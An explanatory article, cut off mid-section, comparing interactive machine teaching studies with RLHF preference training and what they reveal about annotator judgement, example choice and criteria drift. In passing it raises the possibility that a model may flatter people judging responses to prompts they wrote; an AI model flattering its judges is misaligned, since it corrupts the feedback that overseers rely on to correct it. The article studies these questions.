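# What interactive machine teaching research reveals about the quality of human feedback

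## Two ways of training a model with human judgement

Interactive machine teaching is a field of research on people who train machine-learning models themselves. A musician might teach a computer to turn arm movements into sound, or a doctor might teach one to find tumours in X-rays, without either knowing how the algorithm works. Researchers observe which examples these people show the model, how they correct it, and when they decide it has learned enough. The field belongs as much to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, as to machine learning.

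Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also train on human judgement, but they do it differently. They pay people to compare pairs of responses, train a second model on those judgements, and use its scores to adjust the first. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and Weng, 2023) places RLHF at the intersection of artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction, but there is still a gap between the two research communities. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is one attempt to close that gap. It classifies feedback along nine dimensions, which concern the person, the interface or the model.

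Developers often treat the human judgements they pay for as fixed and accurate measurements. Researchers who watched people make judgements while teaching models found reasons to doubt this. But a finding about someone painting on a photograph may not hold for someone comparing two essays. How much carries over depends on how each kind of training works.

### Crayons and the loop of seeing and correcting

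Fails and Olsen (2003) describe Crayons in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*. They built the program for interface designers who wanted a camera to follow a hand or a laser dot but knew nothing about image processing. Such an interface needs a classifier, here a program that assigns every pixel to a category such as "skin" or "background". Writing and tuning one by hand could take weeks or months.

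With Crayons, the designer loads some photographs, gives each category a colour and paints a few strokes of each colour where it belongs. The program trains a classifier on the painted pixels, then shows its predictions for all the other pixels as a transparent tint over the photograph. The designer sees where the tint is wrong, paints there and asks for a new classifier. In the paper's worked example, the first classifier labelled much of a hand as background. After some more strokes of "skin", the second labelled most of the hand correctly but also included pixels beyond its edges, which a third round of painting corrected.

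Fails and Olsen wanted a new classifier within one to three seconds, so they used decision trees, which sort pixels by a chain of yes-or-no questions. They also took a shortcut that made the trees quicker to build but somewhat worse at learning, and designers made up for the loss by correcting more often. Classifiers are normally judged by how well they handle data they weren't trained on, but a Crayons classifier only had to reflect what the designer had expressed so far, since the designer would be there to fix the next mistake.

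Five briefly trained users tried the program on four problems. On each problem, they had to reach 98% agreement with a version the researchers had classified pixel by pixel. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for the laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, and nobody needed more than seven minutes. Fails and Olsen acknowledge that five people are too few for statistics, and they estimated the time for hand programming without measuring it. Their observations of users' behaviour are more useful here. Users who painted a little at a time and frequently checked the result finished sooner than those who painted laboriously before each check. Four of the five said they focused mainly on what the classifier was getting right and wrong. Some painted carelessly and still got a satisfactory classifier.

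The careless painters' bad strokes did no lasting harm, presumably because the painters saw any damage on the screen a moment later and could paint over it. Without that view, their mistakes would have stayed in the model.

A companion paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), gave the approach its name. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) defined it by its updates, which are rapid, focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single input changes much). In interactive machine learning, a person gives input, sees the updated model at once and adjusts the next input. The paper contrasts this with a project in which specialists sorted protein structures into groups, took the result to a meeting with biochemists, wrote down their complaints, such as two proteins not belonging together, and recomputed everything after the meeting.

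Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, argue that the loop is more than a convenience because seeing the model fail prompts people to produce strokes they would not otherwise make. They accept that the same strokes, supplied in one batch, would yield the same classifier. They consider the approach useful when people cannot label the data in advance or do not yet know precisely what they want.

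### The person as teacher

In *Interactive machine teaching* (2020), Ramos, Meek and colleagues gave the person in the loop a larger part. They defined interactive machine teaching as interactive machine learning in which the person "takes the role of a teacher" and aims to create a model, as quoted in *Gesture-aware Interactive Machine Teaching with In-situ Object Annotations* (2022). *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples where and how* (2023) calls this an "opinionated perspective" on interactive machine learning, the opinion being that people already know how to teach and that software should use that knowledge.

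Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, set out the work as a loop with three stages. While planning, the teacher chooses a task and a curriculum, usually a small set of examples. Explaining means showing the examples and pointing out the concepts in them. In the review the teacher lets the model predict cases it has not seen, corrects the errors and revises the curriculum. A teacher, in this sense, is a person who trains a model toward a goal of their own. (Theorists of machine learning also use the phrase "machine teaching" for a mathematical problem, that of computing the best training set for a known algorithm and target, which involves no human teacher.)

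Unlike a bare label, an explanation can describe a concept in detail and be adapted to what the learner knows. In *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020) asked twelve people to teach an imaginary learner called Pixie, voiced by a researcher, to recognise things like a person playing tennis. Participants described the parts (racket, ball, court), the relations between them (the person holds the racket) and how flexible each rule was. Eight of the twelve reported adjusting their explanations to what they thought Pixie knew.

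In active learning, the model takes over the teacher's job of choosing which examples to label, and often picks those whose labels it is least certain about. This can achieve a given accuracy with fewer labels. The technical literature calls whoever supplies the labels an "oracle", although people do not behave like one. Active learning can also be used within a teaching session. Sultanum and colleagues describe the model proposing examples while the teacher stays in charge of the rest.

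### From a comparison to a changed model

Preference training changes a language model so that it produces responses people are predicted to prefer. Its standard form is RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an RLHF pipeline that starts from a model that can already follow instructions.

In one of Lambert's illustrations of style, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One response briskly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and an early night. Suppose a developer shows both to an annotator, a person (usually paid) who judges outputs under criteria written by someone else. The annotator picks the warmer response, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

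The developer uses many thousands of such labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the predicted quality. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. People never read most of the responses the reward model scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same comparisons.

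The step from comparisons to numbers usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of response A to prompt $x$, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If the warm response scores one point more than the brisk one, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied the formula to short clips of simulated behaviour, compares it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

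Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from the labels. For every label, the developer computes the penalty $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ and adjusts the reward model to minimise the total. If the model scores the warm response one point higher, a label that agrees adds a penalty of 0.31 and a label that disagrees adds 1.31. If 73 annotators in 100 choose the warm response, the best-fitting gap is about one point.

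The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every response's score doesn't change any of them, so a score means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measure.

The formula also assumes that one hidden score lies behind people's choices and that they depart from it at random. But the 73 labels out of 100 could mean that everyone finds the warm response slightly better and sometimes slips, that 73 people firmly want warmth and 27 firmly want brevity, or that the same people would split differently next week. The fitted gap is one point in all of these cases, so the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish them. The formula further implies that if A leads B by a point and B leads C by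 a point, people will choose A over C 88% of the time. Lambert notes that measured preferences may not follow this pattern, and that treating successive labels as independent ignores any shift in the annotator's preferences during labelling.

Developers discard some of the judgement before they apply the formula. Annotators in one early project marked their preference on an eight-point scale from strong to slight, and the developers then reduced it to a win or loss. In the 2017 study, people could declare two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left the pair out. Lambert adds that the chosen response is often not correct, because it was only preferred to the alternative and both may be wrong.

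### Oversight, and what people still supply

Oversight means people checking a model's work in order to correct, approve or reject it. A programmer deciding whether to accept a model's proposed code change does much the same thing as an annotator, since both judge an output against a standard. The 2017 study calls the person comparing clips the "human overseer". The difference is that an approval lets one piece of work through, while a preference label slightly changes every later response. In products the two can overlap, because developers may use a user's thumbs-up or choice between two answers for evaluation or training.

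People now share this work with machines. According to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book, models have largely replaced people in writing the example answers that teach a language model to follow instructions. Programs check what can be verified automatically, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. For much of the rest, developers use AI feedback, in which one language model judges the responses of another. The judging model may work from a written set of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, or from a rubric, a list of criteria for a single prompt. Lambert's example is a rubric for a request for museum exhibits, which combines hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, with softer criteria, such as clear and engaging language.

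A human preference label costs a dollar or more and a prompt can cost more than ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Laboratories still buy human labels, and Lambert reports that the industry regards them as a competitive advantage. People also write prompts, build evaluation tests and reference answers, and design tasks at the limit of what models can do. Some pipelines send the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the proportions of human and AI judgements used for the latest models.

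Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, which leans in one direction. The rule may well hold as a comparison, but it understates the bias in human labels. The same book lists flattery, length and formatting among the things that sway human judges. Wider use of AI feedback does not avoid human error either, because someone wrote the principles that the judging model applies, and a mistake in them affects every judgement.

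### Where the two settings differ

Feng and colleagues write that the person has agency in interactive machine teaching, whereas in RLHF the person is "merely an oracle" for the algorithm to query. This is roughly right, but it treats several differences with separate consequences as one.

| | Interactive machine teaching | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal is it? | The teacher's own | The developer's, passed on as written instructions |
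| Who picks the material? | The teacher, sometimes with suggestions from the model | The developer chooses or commissions prompts; models write the responses |
| Does the person see the model change? | Yes, often within seconds | Rarely; the developer trains on the labels later |
| How many people judge? | Usually one | Many, pooled into one reward model |
| How well can they check the output? | Often at a glance, or by trying the model out | Easily for tone, poorly for long or specialised work |

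A teacher may redefine "skin" halfway through because the goal is the teacher's own, whereas an annotator who does so departs from somebody else's instructions. Findings about people revising their criteria therefore apply to annotators only where the instructions leave room for personal judgement. How much room they leave in practice is unclear, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values. It helps the comparison that people in teaching experiments resemble annotators more than the definition of a teacher suggests. Fails and Olsen gave their users the four problems and already had the correct answers, and Sultanum and colleagues told each participant which concept to teach.

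Unlike teachers, who can choose bad examples, annotators mostly judge the examples they are given, much like the person who answers queries in active learning. We can therefore learn little about annotators from findings on how people select examples, but rather more about developers, who decide which prompts to collect. The current model's behavior also limits what annotators can compare, because developers prefer comparisons between responses from that model or a closely related one.

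The most important difference is probably that RLHF annotators don't see how the model responds to their feedback. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes developers collecting feedback offline and then using it to train the reward model. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first batches used for calibration and more likely to be discarded. The training team may see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, while the annotator sees only the next pair of responses. Annotators may therefore never form the habits that teachers form by watching a learner respond. But an error that a Crayons user would have corrected within seconds can stay in a preference dataset until someone audits it, so experiments with a live view of the model may understate the harm such errors do. A reward model must also predict judgements on cases it hasn't been shown, which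 Crayons avoided, and further training can magnify its mistakes.

Studies of single teachers can show how consistent a person is over time, which bears directly on annotators, but not what happens when a developer pools feedback from people who want different things. Pooling protects against one person's random mistakes, but not against a bias that the annotators share. Random mistakes could spoil a model trained by a single teacher, so they may look worse in the teaching studies than they would in a large dataset.

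The two methods also differ in how hard the judging is. Anyone can see whether a tint covers a hand, so experiments on simple images will tend to show judges at their best. Preference training assumes only that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This may not be true of a long proof or a large program, and the judge may fall back on whatever is easy to see. The problem is more pressing when machines take the easy comparisons, because people are left with the outputs that are hardest to check.

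### Three grades of evidence

Because of these differences, we can't apply results from one setting directly to the other. The failures that studies of teachers predict for language models fall into three grades.

The highest level of evidence is "shown in language-model feedback", which means someone has observed the failure in people judging language-model responses or in a model trained on their judgements. A preference for longer answers is one example. A failure "shown only in similar tasks" has appeared where people label images, teach simulated robots or answer surveys, and the reason to expect it in language-model feedback is that the tasks are alike. One example is the delay Fails and Olsen saw in users who painted at length before looking at the result. "Not tested" covers predictions that follow from a plausible mechanism but that nobody has checked. For example, teachers routinely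 judge responses to their own material, and Lambert mentions as an open question whether people should judge responses to prompts they wrote, given that the model may flatter them.

The grades record where someone has seen a failure but don't measure its size. Within the highest grade, it also matters whether researchers found the fault in the labels or in the trained model, because the reward model may reduce or amplify a fault in the labels.

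## How people choose the examples they teach with

A Crayons user decides where to paint, and the classifier learns only from the painted pixels. If the user labels only the palm as "skin", the classifier may miss the fingertips even though every label is correct.

### Clear cases first

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which things a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first laid out photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card. They then held up cards one at a time and told the robot each card's label, using as few cards as they thought necessary. Participants didn't know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing. Its behaviour gave them no reason to prefer one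 card to another.

Twenty of the 31 participants began with the object they had rated most graspable, and six with the least graspable. Nobody began near the point where their own labels changed from graspable to not graspable. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. Fourteen people then showed cards from both ends and worked inward, another 14 moved along the ruler in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. Those three could talk freely to the robot and had explained why each object was graspable. Khan and colleagues suspect that the three thought they had stated the rule and needed no counterexamples. All 15 people who could say only the two labels included objects that were not graspable.

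Starting with the most extreme examples is a poor way to teach a learner that only has to find a cut-off on a line. Suppose 100 cards lie in order, the label changes between card 62 and card 63, and the learner knows only that there is one cut-off. A teacher can finish with two labels, card 62 as "not graspable" and card 63 as "graspable", because only one cut-off fits both. In active learning, the learner can ask about the card in the middle of the range that is still open. Each answer halves the possibilities, so it needs at most seven labels. Someone who draws cards at random needs 67 draws on average to turn up both card 62 and card 63. A teacher who starts with cards 1 and 100 leaves 99 possible cut-offs, and if the learner then guesses the middle one, it gets cards 51 to 62 wrong.

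The lecture slides *A Computational Teaching Theory* show that error shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with $n$ random examples and as $1/2^n$ with $n$ well-chosen questions. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, however many cards there are.

### Why extreme cases can help

Khan and colleagues defend the people who worked inward by pointing out that real objects differ in many ways at once. A watermelon and a small stool might lie next to each other on the ruler, on either side of the cut-off, but they also differ in colour, shape and edibility. A learner that doesn't know which property matters could conclude from these two cards that people can't pick up food.

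To make this precise, they describe each object by $d$ features with values between 0 and 1. Only the first feature matters, and its cut-off is at ½. The learner considers rules that use a single feature and picks at random among all the rules that fit the examples so far. The teacher shows one positive example, with value $a$ on the relevant feature, and one negative example, with value $b$. On every other feature the two examples lie some accidental distance apart, and $c$ is the sum of those distances. The learner's expected error is then

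$$R = \frac{(\tfrac12 - b)^2 + (a - \tfrac12)^2 + c}{2\,(a - b + c)}$$

A rule about the wrong feature is wrong half the time, and the larger $c$ is, the more of these rules survive. The teacher can offset them by leaving room for many rules about the right feature, even if some of those are inaccurate. The error is lowest when

$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c + 1}{2}, \qquad b = 1 - a$$

With no irrelevant features, $c$ is 0 and both examples belong at the cut-off, as with the 100 cards. With ten features, $c$ averages 3 and the best values are about 0.94 and 0.06, close to the two ends. Two examples at the cut-off would leave the learner with an error of 50%, no better than guessing, while the two extremes reduce it to about 44%. The gain is modest, but further examples quickly eliminate the irrelevant features, because accidental values rarely match the labels. The best examples then move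 toward the cut-off, to about 0.82 and 0.18 for the second pair and 0.61 and 0.39 for the fourth.

Khan and colleagues built this theory after seeing what people did, and it doesn't explain the people who moved along the ruler in one direction or left out the negative cases. Still, it makes starting with clear examples look reasonable for any learner that has to work out which properties matter, though never moving beyond them would do damage.

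### A hundred people train their phones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, studied 100 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, as they trained a phone to tell apart three objects of one type, such as three jars of spice. Only one of them claimed extensive knowledge of machine learning. Each person took 30 training photographs of each object, tested the recogniser on 15 new photographs, and then did both again. Together with 15 photographs from before any training, this came to 225 a person and 22,500 in all. The instructions asked for a recogniser that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and promised a bonus for passing a robustness test. (There was no such test. The researchers only checked that the photographs were usable.)

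The researchers recorded whether people varied the size of the object in the frame, the viewpoint, the background and the lighting. In the first round, 77 of the 100 varied at least one of these. Sixty-five varied the size and 63 the viewpoint, but only 39 varied the background and 19 the lighting, and 11 varied all four. Of the 23 who varied nothing, five spoke of a need for consistency, which one described as "Keeping the pictures the same." Another 47 people gave some objects more variety than others, which might teach a recogniser to associate a cluttered background with a particular object, such as cumin.

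Almost everyone photographed the label, which appeared in 85% of the average person's training pictures. The label was a good choice because it gives a clear and distinctive view, although many people seem to have assumed that the phone would read the words. Only four people also photographed the contents, such as cinnamon powder.

The test photographs were more uniform than the training photographs. Thirty people varied nothing in their test photographs, only 21 varied the background, and only six varied the lighting. This is partly because five test photographs of an object leave less room for variety than 30 training photographs. But nobody tested the recogniser on an opened jar or loose powder, not even the people who had trained it on them.

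After the test, Hong and colleagues asked people what they would do differently. Twenty-two said they would change nothing, 19 didn't know, and 22 said they would add variety, and 13 of them then added a kind they hadn't used before. The only statistically significant change across the whole group was a loss of variety, with fewer people varying the background in the second round. The researchers suspect people were trying to make their training photographs look more like their test photographs. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false identifications and missed ones, rose from 0.746 to 0.749.

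The 22 participants who would change nothing had averaged 0.981 on their first test, which implies an average of about 0.68 for the other 78. Their satisfaction was reasonable given what they had seen. But they had taken the test photographs themselves, and Hong and colleagues couldn't test the recognisers on a common set because everyone had different objects. These participants may have trained their recognisers well, picked objects that look nothing alike or set an easy test. The scores don't show which, and the participants had no way of knowing.

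### Experience and advice

People who build models for their own work make similar choices. Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, interviewed 14 people without formal training in machine learning and ten consultants who help such people, and surveyed 98 more non-experts. When a model did badly, the only remedy most non-experts knew was to add more data. They tended to pick test cases that were all positive. Almost all judged a model by its percentage accuracy alone, and some put it to use as soon as that number looked good. None mentioned checking whether it would work on new kinds of data, whereas the consultants worried about this constantly and watched their models closely for weeks after release.

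A narrow set of examples isn't always a problem. One of the non-experts built a program that recognised household noises, such as a microwave finishing, from recordings of his own home. It worked only in that home, but he didn't need it to work anywhere else. Narrow examples are more of a problem for a chatbot meant for the general public, which has to work far beyond the situations from which its developer collected examples.

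Experienced teachers also start with clear cases, but then look for difficult ones. Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019), in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, watched six people with more than a year's practice build a classifier for articles about film and television, using a collection of 90,000 documents. Most searched for keywords to find positive examples, and some then drew random documents to find negative ones. Next they looked for documents that the model scored near the middle of its range. Once the model separated the positives from the negatives cleanly, they tried to find documents it would get wrong, and several often switched search methods to find different kinds of documents.

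The experts also described a final check, although only one of them had time to do it. They would look at about ten documents that the model had classed as positive and count how many really were. This check can't reveal articles about film that the model has missed.

Wall and colleagues then turned the experts' habits into on-screen tips and asked 24 novices to build a classifier for travel articles in 45 minutes. Novices who received the tips reached a median F1 score of 0.24, against 0.22 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Three experts reached 0.29. According to the abstract, the tips made the task feel less demanding, but ratings of effort and mental demand did not differ significantly between the two novice groups.

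Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, had more success with advice. They found that people often don't produce the best sequence of examples by themselves, and that instructions based on the mathematics of teaching substantially improved their choices in three kinds of task. One set of instructions covers any concept that consists of a list of requirements. Suppose that paper shapes vary in colour and size, and that a "house" is a pink triangle of any size on top of a square of any size and colour.

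1. Show one house. Each of its six properties (the colour, shape and size of both pieces) may or may not be a requirement, so 64 rules are possible.
2. Show a second house with both sizes and the colour of the square changed. These three properties can't be requirements, which leaves eight rules.
3. Show three near misses, each of which breaks one requirement: a green triangle on a square, a pink circle on a square, and a pink triangle on a circle. Each one halves the number of rules, until only the right one is left.

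Five examples are enough, and three of them lie just outside the boundary. But this method requires knowing the concept exactly and how the learner uses examples. Nobody has a comparable method for teaching a concept like "articles about travel", which is probably why Wall and colleagues' tips were vaguer and helped less.

### When the learner picks the questions

An alternative to improving the teacher is to let the model choose the examples. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a robot called Simon four concepts of this kind, including the house. One paper shape could be placed above another in 552 ways. In the first session Simon asked no questions, and only six people taught it exactly the right rule. Five good examples would have been enough, but the other 18 people left some of the possibilities uncovered.

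In the other three sessions, Simon could request a particular shape. It kept a list of the rules that best fitted the examples and looked for a combination that divided them most evenly, so that either answer would eliminate many of them. Simon learned more accurately and from fewer examples in all three sessions than in the first. The size of the improvement is a little uncertain, because everyone taught the silent robot first and may have improved with practice.

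The sessions differed in when Simon asked questions. In one, it asked after every labelled example. Amershi and colleagues report in their 2014 review that people found the constant questions annoying, and that some said they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. Reactions in the original paper were milder. People rated all three kinds of session with questions as more enjoyable than the silent one, and one participant found the constant questions easy because "I didn't have to think", which is much the same experience that others complained about. When the robot takes care of coverage, the teacher may stop keeping track of what has been covered.

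Cakmak and colleagues tried two compromises. In the first, Simon asked only after an example that had taught it nothing, or when more than 80% of the possible combinations would teach it nothing. In the second, it asked only when the teacher invited a question. People felt more in control with both, and two-thirds preferred the second. But some people found Simon's questions in the first version random, and others forgot to invite questions in the second. Questions in any form saved little time, because teachers carried on after Simon had found the rule.

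All these questions were requests for a label. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz also consider robots that ask for a demonstration or about a feature. In the house task, asking whether size matters would be quicker than inferring the answer from several examples.

Preference annotators are in roughly the same position as the people Simon questioned after every example, except that annotators have usually never had the overview that some of those people lost. They are unlikely to notice that a whole type of request is missing from the pairs they judge.

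### What the screen offers

Software can also change which examples are available while leaving the choice to the person. *CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) describes an image-search program of the same name that people could teach distinctions such as "product photo". The user dragged in some images that fitted and some that didn't. The program worked out which visual properties, such as colour, edges or texture, distinguished the two groups, and reordered the search results.

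Twelve people tried six versions of the screen. They produced better rules, with fewer examples and in less time, when it showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches than when it showed the full ranking of about 1,000 images. Adding the images about which the program was least certain made no significant difference to quality. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that the full ranking led people to label images from its ambiguous middle, which the program had trouble classifying. If so, borderline examples helped little here, unlike with the 100 cards. A borderline example teaches a learner only if the learner can represent the difference between the two sides, and colour and texture don't fully capture what makes an image a "product photo".

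However, the best matches for a rule tend to look alike. *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2009) therefore compared a screen of the best and worst matches with four screens that gave an overview of the whole collection. In one overview, the program added images one by one, each unlike those already on the screen but typical of those still left out. To measure quality, the researchers removed ten target images for each concept from the search results and calculated where the finished rule would rank them. Across the 20 participants, the targets ranked 178th on average with the overview screens and 223rd with the best and worst matches (lower is better). So people chose better examples when they could see more of the variety, without any instructions on how to teach.

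Participants still didn't know when to stop. With the overview screens, they reached their best rule after 108 seconds on average, then continued for another 89 seconds and worsened the targets' ranking by 49 places. With the best-and-worst screen, they continued for 56 seconds and worsened it by 74 places. Adding more data, the standard remedy among Yang and colleagues' non-experts, made the ranking worse here, and participants had no reliable way of noticing because they couldn't see how the targets ranked.

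### Who writes the prompts

In preference training, an example consists of a prompt and two responses, and the person who judges the responses has usually chosen neither the prompt nor the responses. Developers take prompts from records of what users have typed, pay people to write them, or have a model generate them. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked contractors to write the first prompts and later relied mainly on prompts that customers had submitted. Each source probably misses different kinds of prompts.

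People paid to write prompts are the closest to Hong and colleagues' phone users, because they have to imagine the situations in which a model will be used. They will probably vary the topic, the obvious choice, but may be less likely to think of spelling mistakes, missing context, false assumptions or a user who switches language halfway through.

Requests from real users contain all of these, since the users weren't trying to teach anyone. But rare requests are few even in a large sample. If one request in 10,000 concerns a medicine overdose, a sample of 50,000 contains about five. Users also adapt to what a model can do. Amershi and colleagues' review describes music students who trained gesture-controlled instruments and sometimes changed their goals to suit what the program had learned. People who find a chatbot bad at something may likewise stop asking for it, and the developer's records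 will then show little demand.

In red-teaming, people try to provoke harmful or faulty responses, much as Wall and colleagues' experts tried to break their classifiers. This is the most direct remedy for a set of examples that covers only typical cases. But it still depends on what the testers think to try, and most of the phone users overlooked lighting even though instructions and a bonus encouraged them to vary their examples.

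Developers can also use models to choose the comparisons. In the 2017 study of simulated behaviour, people were shown the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Methods that choose from a collection of prompts are also limited to the prompts in that collection.

Tests of a reward model can have the same gaps as its training data. Developers normally set aside some of the labels and measure how well the reward model predicts them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took the training and test prompts from different customers, so that a model couldn't do well merely because it had seen one customer's requests before. But a type of request that no customer made is missing from both sets, so the test result could look as reassuring as 0.981 did despite the gap.

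Language models may have less trouble than the phones did, because they have learned from far more varied text than annotators could ever write and may apply what they learn from typical prompts to unusual ones. Their developers are also more like Yang and colleagues' consultants than like the non-experts. But training pushes a language model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so a mistake by the reward model on an unfamiliar type of prompt can do more damage than a phone misidentifying a jar of spice.

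In the studies of teachers, most people include varied examples as well as typical ones, but mainly the kinds of variety they notice, and what they overlook in training tends to be missing from their tests too. For feedback on language models, both patterns are predictions that belong in the grade "shown only in similar tasks". A developer could check for them by collecting test prompts in a different way from the training prompts, for example by testing a reward model trained on customers' requests against comparisons based on red-teamers' prompts. People may agree less with one another on such prompts, but if the reward model's accuracy falls by much more than that disagreement would explain, the original test missed a gap in the model's training.

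## How criteria change while a person is judging

People can change their standard for judging examples as they apply it. Someone sorting web pages into "about cats" and "not about cats" will soon come across a cat poster, a cat owner's blog and a page about lions. Each decision helps them work out what "about cats" means, and what they decide at page 150 may not fit the labels they gave the first 149. Most training methods, however, assume that people have the standard from the start and apply it unchanged.

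### Experts who changed their labels

In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) called the change in a person's criteria during labeling "concept evolution" and warned that it makes labels inconsistent. To find out how common it is, they had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. According to Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, the two sets agreed on 81.7% of the pages on average, so a typical expert changed about 37 labels.

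Part of this was probably random inconsistency, since people rarely judge everything the same way twice. The researchers therefore tested whether each expert's changes leaned in one direction. Someone who wavers over borderline pages should switch from yes to no about as often as from no to yes. If an expert changed 37 labels, chance could easily produce a split of 19 to 18 but would be unlikely to produce one as uneven as 25 to 12 (p < 0.05). For six of the nine experts, the changes leaned significantly in one direction, which suggests that their standards had become stricter or looser.

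The true number may be higher, because this kind of test misses changes that cancel out. An expert who began to count lions and stopped counting posters might have quite a different concept and still pass. However, because of the four-week gap, it is unclear whether the labelling itself changed the experts' standards or whether those standards changed in the meantime.

Ordinary labelling software offers two boxes, yes and no, and keeps no record of why a page went into either. Kulesza and colleagues' alternative, structured labelling, lets people organise the pages within each box:

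1. The labeller puts the clear cases into "definitely cat" or "definitely not cat".
2. When a page is hard to place, such as a cat poster, the labeller starts a new group for it inside one of the boxes and tags the group "cat poster".
3. Later posters go into the same group, and the tag reminds the labeller of the earlier decision.
4. As the concept becomes clearer, the labeller can split or merge groups, or move a whole group to the other box. Moving the posters from yes to no corrects all their labels at once.

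An assisted version also suggests a group for each new page and shows similar pages. The patent *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning* describes a method in which the software can find similar pages by comparing their words and giving more weight to rare ones.

In a controlled study, people using structured labelling revised their labels significantly more often than people using the two boxes. They also labelled more consistently, because revising brought their early labels into line with later ones, and they preferred the new method. However, the consistency of a person's labels doesn't show whether the concept they applied was a good one.

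### Grading to find the criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw something similar in people judging a language model's outputs, and named it criteria drift. They built EvalGen, a program that helps developers create automatic tests for these outputs. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several candidate tests for each one, using either short pieces of code or questions for a judging model. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that agree best with those grades.

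Nine developers who used language models in their work tried EvalGen, most of them on a prompt that extracted the names of things such as companies from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. One developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five of the nine kept saying things like "I guess" while grading.

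Five developers wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first marked an output as bad if even one extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided that most of the names should be proper nouns. Another developer noticed that the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and only then began to wonder which one a rule about hashtags should forbid.

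One developer twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues point out that this may be good labelling practice, but it doesn't help a program learn what the developer wants. The grades would also mislead anyone who checked them for consistency, because they didn't show that the developer's opinion had changed.

EvalGen only partly supported these changes. Developers could change earlier grades, and several did, but to add a criterion they had to finish the process and start again. When Shankar and colleagues asked developers whether the finished tests matched their grades, the answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The main reason for low confidence was that people were still unsure of their criteria while grading. The study was small and had no comparison group, so we can't use it to estimate how often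 criteria drift occurs. But it is enough to classify the failure as "shown in language-model feedback", at least for people who judge by their own criteria.

### Learning, lowering and overfitting

A changed criterion can be better or worse than the original, depending on why it changed.

Sometimes judging outputs helps people recognize what they wanted all along. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), a dietitian read a model's weight-loss advice recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling, and added a criterion that ruled both out. The dietitian would presumably have objected to these diets beforehand but hadn't thought to list them. In cases like this, the new criterion is better, and any earlier labels that conflict with it are mistakes by the person's own standard.

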